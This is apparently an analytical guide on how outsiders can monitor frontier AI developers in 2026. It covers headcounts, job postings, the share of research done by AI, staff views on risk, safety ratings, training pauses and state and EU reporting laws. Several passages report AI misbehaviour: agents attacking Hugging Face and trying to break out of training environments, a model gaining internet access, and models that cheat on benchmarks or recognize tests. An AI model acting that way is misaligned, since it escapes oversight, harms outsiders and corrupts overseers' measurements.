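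How a revenue figure is defined matters more than whether it came from a leaked document or someone's memory of a meeting. For each figure, a profile should record the period it covers, whether it includes sales through partners, and who supplied it.

### Headcounts and job postings

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. For companies that publish no total, analysts often count the people who list the company as their employer on LinkedIn. This count includes former employees who never updated their profiles and misses employees who don't have one. Analysts can use Anthropic's official number to estimate the error. If LinkedIn showed 6,000 Anthropic employees on the same date, the official number would be about 12% lower, and an analyst could reduce a rival's count by the same percentage, assuming that its staff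 use LinkedIn in the same way. That assumption is weakest for Chinese companies, because LinkedIn closed its mainland service in 2023.

Job postings show where a company wants to grow. Epoch AI's Frontier Lab Hiring is a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings. Companies remove a listing once they fill or drop the job, so much of this evidence would disappear without an archive.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized leading developers' job openings as of early March. Over the past year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research roles made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

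The more specific postings are more useful to a monitor. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips. Anthropic had none, and was instead hiring engineers to oversee data centers that other companies design and build, and lawyers to negotiate the contracts, which fits the commitments in its prospectus. OpenAI also had 15 openings for a consumer device. One mentioned a camera for a battery-powered product, and another involved running models on the device. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, including specialists in nuclear weapons and explosives.

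A job opening is evidence that a developer intends to hire, but it doesn't show how many people already work there. Denain and Hutcheson point out that 20 openings could belong to a large team that is growing or to one that doesn't exist yet, and that a single listing could produce ten hires or none. Shares can also mislead, because a small percentage of listings can still be many jobs. OpenAI's 21 chip roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 openings, so the 7% that were for research amounted to around 50 jobs.

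AI may be making hiring a weaker indicator of how much research a developer does. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* cites a report by the Anthropic Institute, which found that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. About a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. A drop in research job postings could therefore mean either that a developer is doing less research or that it is using its models for more of the work.

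### How much of the research does AI do?

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues, so most of the evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic has published several measures for 2026, and they give very different impressions:

| Measure at Anthropic | Value | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | May |
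| Agents' share of the hours worked by agents and the staff directing them | 86% (95% in research) | August |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | August |

The middle row converts ratios of 6 to 1 and 19 to 1 from Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Hours are a poor measure of contribution, because ten agents can spend a night on ideas that fail. Code is a better measure, but a person may still have decided what it should do.

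The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads comes closest to what a monitor wants to know. Anthropic published a figure of 26% in September 2026 as part of an index of research automation, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" work that reaches a level Anthropic calls AL4. People still supervise at that level, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research runs without them.

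Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate work that it or a similar model did. If Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, part of the increase could come from that change. Researchers could test for both problems by having people, or another company's model, rate a random sample of the work without being told who led it.

No outsider has published such a test. METR's study inside Anthropic measured how fast the models had improved, not who led the work. Rating bias alone probably can't explain an increase from under 1% to 26%, but the exact share is much less certain.

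The prospectus gives some indirect support. Mowshowitz reads it as making AI-driven AI research the core of the business plan. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic also warns investors that this work could make its models advance faster than its safety measures. The company has legal reasons to be careful in a prospectus, but the warning doesn't show how much of the work is automated.

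OpenAI reported a milestone instead of a share. On September 6 it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour agent tasks needed human intervention. A monitor can't convert this milestone into a percentage or use it to rank the two companies, but it could ask both for the same numbers, such as the share of multi-day tasks that agents finish without help.

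### Anthropic and DeepSeek compared

DeepSeek publishes far less about its business. Much of what outsiders know comes from a transcript leaked online during its first institutional funding round, in July 2026. The transcript covers a session of about four hours in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked some of Liang's reported statements. Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. They found the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but put it at eight or ten to one for training, which would make the same chips equal to only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. They also estimated that 16,000 chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current customer demand, which makes the number believable but doesn't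 confirm it.

| Field | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Voting rights set out in prospectus | Founder-led; terms agreed with new investors not public |
| Revenue | $33.2bn booked, January–September 2026 | Outside estimates only |
| Funding | $141bn raised by June 2026 | First institutional round in July 2026 |
| Staff | About 5,300 | No official total; papers name contributors |
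| Computing supply | Contracts by supplier, in dollars | About 16,000 Huawei chips, from the leak; Nvidia stock uncertain |
| Models | System cards, but no parameter or token counts | Weights, parameter counts and token counts |
| Security | Risk factors and its own incident reports | Mostly outsiders' findings |
| Research done by AI | Several internal measures | No known measure |
| Safety commitments | Published framework | No comparable framework known |

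Anthropic is better documented than DeepSeek in every row except the one on models. Anyone can estimate the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from two published numbers, but Anthropic releases neither number for Claude. DeepSeek may also become harder to follow. Bloomberg reported on July 25 that the company had paused its next funding round. Liang was reportedly frustrated by the leak and may be less specific with investors next time.

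## What do people inside the developers think about risk, and how can an outsider tell?

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage without fast and sensible intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". A colleague wrote in an internal chat that they had all been saying the same thing.

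A monitor should record separately what leaders say, what staff believe, and what the organization does when caution conflicts with its other goals, because evidence about one can be a poor guide to the others.

### Why costly acts are better evidence

Both a careful developer and an indifferent one can publish a warning, because a warning costs almost nothing. An indifferent developer is much less likely to give up revenue or time. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

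Odds after = odds before × (chance that a careful developer does this ÷ chance that an indifferent one does)

Suppose a monitor thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or indifferent. If 90% of careful developers and 70% of indifferent ones would publish a warning, seeing a warning raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 56%. If 40% of careful developers but only 10% of indifferent ones would hold back a finished model, seeing one held back raises it from 50% to 80%. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the two results is typical.

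Cost matters only because indifferent developers are unlikely to do something costly. If 30% of them would also hold a model back, perhaps because it has bugs, the probability that the developer cares about safety rises to only 57%. For every costly act, a monitor therefore has to ask whether a company with no interest in safety would have done it anyway.

### Public statements and leaks

Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that SpaceX's Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, and that Amodei has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The two numbers aren't comparable, because Amodei's bad outcome could include disasters that humanity survives. Critics often dismiss such warnings as advertising for powerful products, or as a way to get regulation that favors the leading companies. Quartz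 read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement.

Leaks suggest that many employees sound no calmer about risk when customers can't hear them, which would be surprising if the warnings were only marketing. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, draws on internal messages and interviews with a dozen employees across several companies. It describes researchers discussing the same fears in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and six sources said that some workers were urging top executives to pause. Leaks are also biased, because the leaker picks the messages and an employee without worries has little reason to call a reporter. The article discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

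Leaders' silence about risk can be hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) noted that DeepSeek's leaders do not discuss extreme risks, but also that Beijing had told the company not to engage with the media without approval, so their silence reveals almost nothing about their views. At Google, DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while the parent company's leaders did not. A monitor that codes "Google" as one speaker would miss that difference.

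### Safety frameworks, system cards, lobbying and lawsuits

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Its revisions are often more informative than its text, because they show which promises the developer gave up when keeping them looked likely to become burdensome. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

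The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with a durable one. A monitor should keep every version of each framework and note who makes the decisions and what conditions are attached to each promise. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

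A developer can have a well-written safety framework and still have poor safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the text of developers' frameworks against weighted criteria. It gave xAI, now SpaceXAI, 75% for a culture of speaking up, because its framework clearly promised to protect whistleblowers. Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave it an F for governance and accountability.

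System cards and risk reports contain more technical evidence, but the developer chooses the tests and writes the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 judgment that its models posed a very low risk of automating research. Because the models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, Anthropic based the judgment mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, since a sample that size would miss that much disagreement about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶). Anthropic's employees also have a stake in the answer.

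Lobbying costs money and can change laws that bind the company, so it is usually better evidence than a speech. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages did not match their positions on legislation and their commercial conduct. However, much lobbying happens in private meetings or through trade associations, where outsiders can't tell what each company wanted.

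Court records can come closer to what people privately think, because a judge can make a company hand over messages it never meant to publish. But the opposing lawyers choose which messages to quote, and most cases concern past harm. The wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google over chatbots and suicide could reveal how the companies handled warnings about users, but they would probably reveal little about how the companies see the risk of losing control of a future model.

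### Resignations and interviews

Coxon gave up his job, and in November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The pledge makes a financial motive less likely. Fortune (2026) reported that two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what people intend.

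Such a post is probably less risky for an Anthropic employee than for someone at Meta. Anthropic's leaders say similar things themselves, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement. A shortage of alarmed posts from Meta's staff is therefore weak evidence that they are calm.

If the most worried people resign, the remaining staff will seem less worried on average even though nobody has changed their mind. But some worried people stay or join. In the week he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

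The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about AI risk. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes the 12 interviews published so far, out of 22 recorded. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. DeepMind's Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced it. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because DeepMind pays her. Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews help explain why people stay but can't show how many staff share these views.

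### What 1,134 signatures show

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number had grown to 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it, and later reached 1,386, from nearly a dozen firms.

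akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, breaks the signatures down by employer: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so its signatories were about 10% of its staff, or slightly more if it had fewer people in July.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 90% disagreed. Some never saw the statement, some were on holiday, and some never sign anything. Assuming that nobody signed who disagreed, the share who agree is:

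Share who agree = share who signed ÷ chance that someone who agrees signs

| Chance that someone who agrees signs | Implied share of Anthropic staff who agree |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% |

The signatures alone are compatible with every row. They set a minimum of 10% and no maximum.

Comparing companies is even less reliable. There is no official headcount for OpenAI, so its 330 signatures could be 7% of 5,000 employees or 4% of 8,000. If the true share is 5%, Anthropic's staff would look twice as concerned. But opinion could be identical at both companies if Anthropic employees who agreed were twice as likely to sign as OpenAI employees who agreed. That is plausible, because Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed. The list also doesn't consistently separate DeepMind from the rest of Google, so it is unclear whether to treat Google's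 191 signatures as 3% of a laboratory of 6,000 people or 0.1% of a company of 190,000.

The timing also suggests selection. About 82% of the eventual signatures were in place by the end of launch day, so the organizers had presumably gathered most of them beforehand through people they could reach and trust. About a quarter of the launch signatories were anonymous. Anonymity makes signing less risky, but only for employees who trust the organizers to keep their names secret.

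Signing also commits people to very little. The Decoder points out that the statement doesn't call for a pause and that the signatories disagree with one another. OpenAI itself endorsed the idea, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so its employees weren't defying the company by signing.

Other letters have been riskier to sign. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees pressed their own companies to resist military demands for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Only 13 current and former employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and The Hill reported that six of them did so anonymously. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns in public. Because signing can be risky, a letter with few names can be stronger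 evidence of concern than one with many.

### Surveys

A survey can avoid some of these problems because its organizers choose whom to ask, but most published surveys cover AI researchers in general. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered its question on human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe harm to humanity, gave an average probability of 18% and a median of 10%. Smartmania reports that about a tenth of those contacted responded to the survey. If everyone else had answered zero, the average would have been about 1.8%, and if everyone else had answered 100%, it would have been about 91.8%. Neither extreme is likely, but the responses alone don't determine what the average would have been if everyone had answered.

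Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named an existential threat, and the share was similar in industry and academia. This is consistent with AI Impacts' result, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about how people will misuse AI next year.

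In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The survey's value as evidence of what people inside the developers think depends on how many of the respondents work there.

Staff at frontier developers seem to differ from other researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on in-depth interviews with 25 experts. Those at frontier developers regularly discussed AI that improves itself, with encouragement from their superiors, while academics were systematically skeptical. The developers' staff may know more, or they may have absorbed their employers' culture, and 25 interviews can't separate the two explanations.

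The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running an anonymous survey open to staff at six developers, but it has not yet published results. Participation is voluntary and respondents don't have to name their employer, so the survey won't produce a reliable comparison of companies. AIWI checks respondents with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. On the survey page, AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which could put off the cautious employees it needs.

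No survey of a random sample of frontier developers' staff appears to be public. If a developer allowed one, it could use randomized response to protect the people who answer. Each employee secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and tells the truth on tails. If 65% answer "yes", about 50 of those points come from employees who flipped heads, and the other 15 from the half who flipped tails. This means about 30% of the staff hold the view in question, though no single "yes" shows that the person holds it. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about 9 points. The technique gives employees less reason to lie, but it doesn't correct the bias if worried employees are more likely than others to respond.

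### How outsiders score the companies

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators across six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence, which came from public documents and a company survey that five of the nine completed. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the areas. The maximum score is 4.3.

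| Company | Overall | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
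| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling much more capable AI. Because the areas count equally, a company can raise its overall grade by publishing more without becoming any safer. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

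Some of the index's choices are debatable. Companies score higher on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That endorsement is a policy position rather than a safety practice. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is larger than the experts' disagreements. The index also uses evidence only up to June 3, before the pauses of the summer and autumn.

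A newer rating measures how models behave rather than what companies promise. The startup Gray Swan tests models on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, so a single grade for Google would hide how much its results vary across models and tests.

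These results are weak evidence of developers' attitudes to risk. Customers dislike models that cheat, so even a company indifferent to risk would try to fix the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have recognized some of the tests, which could make its result look better than its ordinary behavior. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are among those it rates.

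### Words and conduct in 2026

**Anthropic.** Several months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). These decisions may reflect caution, if Anthropic dropped the pledge because keeping it would have handed the lead to less careful rivals, and still stops work when it finds a specific danger. They may instead reflect commercial interests, if Anthropic dropped the pledge when keeping it might have become expensive, and later paused only work it could spare for a few weeks.

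In his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the developers, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. On its own, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). METR's study inside the company then found that progress in Anthropic's models had sped up, and in November Anthropic sold shares to the public. The study covers months before and after the essay, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down in response, but so far there is no public sign that it did.

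OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's own agents had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after another model gained limited internet access on September 20. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

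The September pause lasted at most eleven days, because training resumed on October 1. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, the pause wasted at most about $750 million of computing time. The real cost was probably much lower, since the chips could do other work.

OpenAI may have paused out of caution, giving up time and a flagship release to fix its defenses. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes offline training environments and agents that tried to break out of them. Commercial motives could also explain the pause, since any company would stop to repair a system that was attacking outsiders, if only to limit lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A pause after a public breach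 is weaker evidence of caution than a pause over a problem nobody outside knows about. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is stronger evidence because it followed internal tests, but it set OpenAI back only about a month, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those weeks, an outsider relying on public statements would have thought training was still paused. Earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

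**Meta.** Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He may sincerely believe that each company can manage risk by checking its own releases, and a delay is a real sacrifice. But the delay also supports his argument against a slowdown that might constrain Meta, and models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily slow development. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", so Zuckerberg evidently doesn't speak for everyone at the company.

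Offers to slow down together are especially hard to test. Axios describes the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, where all would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who were present. The offer requires nothing of OpenAI until its rivals accept. Companies also fear that an agreement among themselves would break antitrust law. Irving thinks they exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own. A developer that is sincere should at least be willing to pay for ways to check compliance, so its treatment of outside evaluators is a better test than its endorsement of a slowdown.

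### A coding scheme

A monitor can record this evidence in a table with one row for each statement or act. Cost runs from 0 (the speaker loses nothing) through 1 (criticism) and 2 (time or money) to 3 (a job or a major product). These are examples from 2026:

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Claim | Cost | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei | Public | Superhuman AI is a "real danger" | 0 | Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February |
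| September | Coxon | Public | Developers are gambling with lives | 3 | Pledged to donate his equity |
| September | Altman | Employees | OpenAI would slow down alongside rivals | 0 | Untested |
| September | OpenAI | Public | Training will resume once safeguards are stronger | 2 | Resumed October 1; fixes to production safeguards unverified |
| September | Zuckerberg | Public | An industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary | 0 | Untested |

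Two people should code each entry independently, because cost is a matter of judgment, and the monitor should publish how often they agree. They should also define in advance what counts as keeping a promise. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and in November Mowshowitz described OpenAI's version as "somewhat embedded". Without a definition that specifies, for example, the number of evaluators and what they can see, coders could keep disagreeing about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

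Mapping AI, a database of people and organizations in US AI policy, already records each person's stance, how publicly they have stated it, and how serious they think the risk is. It gives more weight to what people submit about themselves than to outsiders' observations. That rule is sensible for recording stated beliefs but would be wrong for predicting conduct. The sample entry for Amodei lists him as favoring responsible scaling "rather than pausing" but doesn't date that view. After his September essay, a reader would need the date to know whether the entry is wrong or just outdated.

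## What must developers report to governments, and how quickly do they?

Developers choose most of what goes into their safety frameworks and system cards, but laws now require them to report some information to governments. The requirements in the European Union and California are already in effect, and New York's begin on January 1, 2027. Each law sets a reporting threshold, an amount of training compute or revenue above which a developer must report more.

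| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Reports to government | Models above the threshold, technical documents, serious incidents | Serious incidents, risks from internal use | Same as California, plus registration |
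| Deadline for incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
| Main recipient | European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Made public | Summary of training data | Safety framework, report on each released model, yearly incident summary from 2027 | Same, with the yearly summary from 2028 |
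| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's but add independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls it the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

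A penalty of 3% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic booked in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

### Federal reporting before and after 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 went further than the state laws because it also covered hardware. Anyone with a cluster above the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second had to tell the federal government where it was and how much computing power it had. Developers also had to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests.

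The order's cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit, and the order did not specify which precision to use. By the 8-bit measure, a single building at Stargate Abilene would reach two and a half times the threshold. The filings would therefore have given the government the location and size of most of the sites whose size outsiders now have to estimate from cooling equipment. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

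The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' agreement with federal policy, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that no court can enforce. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The audits' usefulness to a monitor will depend on who picks the auditors, what they can see, and whether anyone publishes their findings.

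### What California and New York ask for

California and New York both distinguish a frontier developer, which has trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, from a large frontier developer, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed amendments in 2026 that bring the state's RAISE Act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

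A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change, which should make it harder to weaken earlier commitments unnoticed. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a copy of the Assembly's version of the amended law, lists what these model reports must contain, including the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Training compute is not on the list, so a developer can keep secret the number that brings it under the law. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

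Developers must publish these reports only when they deploy a model, which means making it available to a third party. A model kept for internal use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, doesn't need one. But large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The summaries are confidential, and New York exempts them from its public records law.

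Outsiders will instead get an annual report with anonymized information about incidents. California's first is due by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, and New York's is due a year later. If a state has received only one or two incident reports, it may have trouble saying anything useful without identifying the company.

New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and large developers have until January 1 to register. Under the Assembly text, a private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a listed company must name only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI would therefore have to disclose much more than Anthropic, which has just gone public. This difference matters little in practice because Anthropic's prospectus already describes its ownership.

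New York is also building some capacity to check what developers submit. A new $55 million center at Binghamton University will test advanced models and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers.

Members of the public can report incidents too, so a monitor that finds evidence of one could file a report. New York's office, however, is only required to review reports from developers.

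### The European Union and China

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American states'. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes it, or after the developer learns that it will, so the notice can arrive during training. Developers of these models must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 points out.

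Until August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. Since August 2, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

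The office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports that the 30 companies' replies concern safety and security, but Mondaq's account is more specific and seems more likely to be right.

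A company that responds to a request with false or incomplete information risks a fine, so its answers should be more reliable than those it gives to a voluntary survey. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests of the model. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, and the Commission has not named the recipients.

China registers services rather than training runs. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register if its service could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services. The rules have no compute threshold and exclude models that a company uses only internally. A monitor can learn from the lists what has launched in China and roughly when, but very little about how the models were trained.

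### Are compute thresholds any use?

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $16 million and 10²⁶ about $160 million, sums that many companies can now afford. At the same utilization, a run using all of Colossus 2 would pass the EU's threshold in less than six hours and the American states' threshold in a little over two days.

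A dangerous model might also stay below the threshold. Barnett argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters that someone monitors, and if every model below the threshold is safe. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous today. At the slow end of estimates for algorithmic progress, a developer could match it in two years with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds only the EU's threshold. At the fast end, the developer would need 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, far below either threshold.

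New York's law counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the total, but not the extra computation a finished model uses when it reasons at length.

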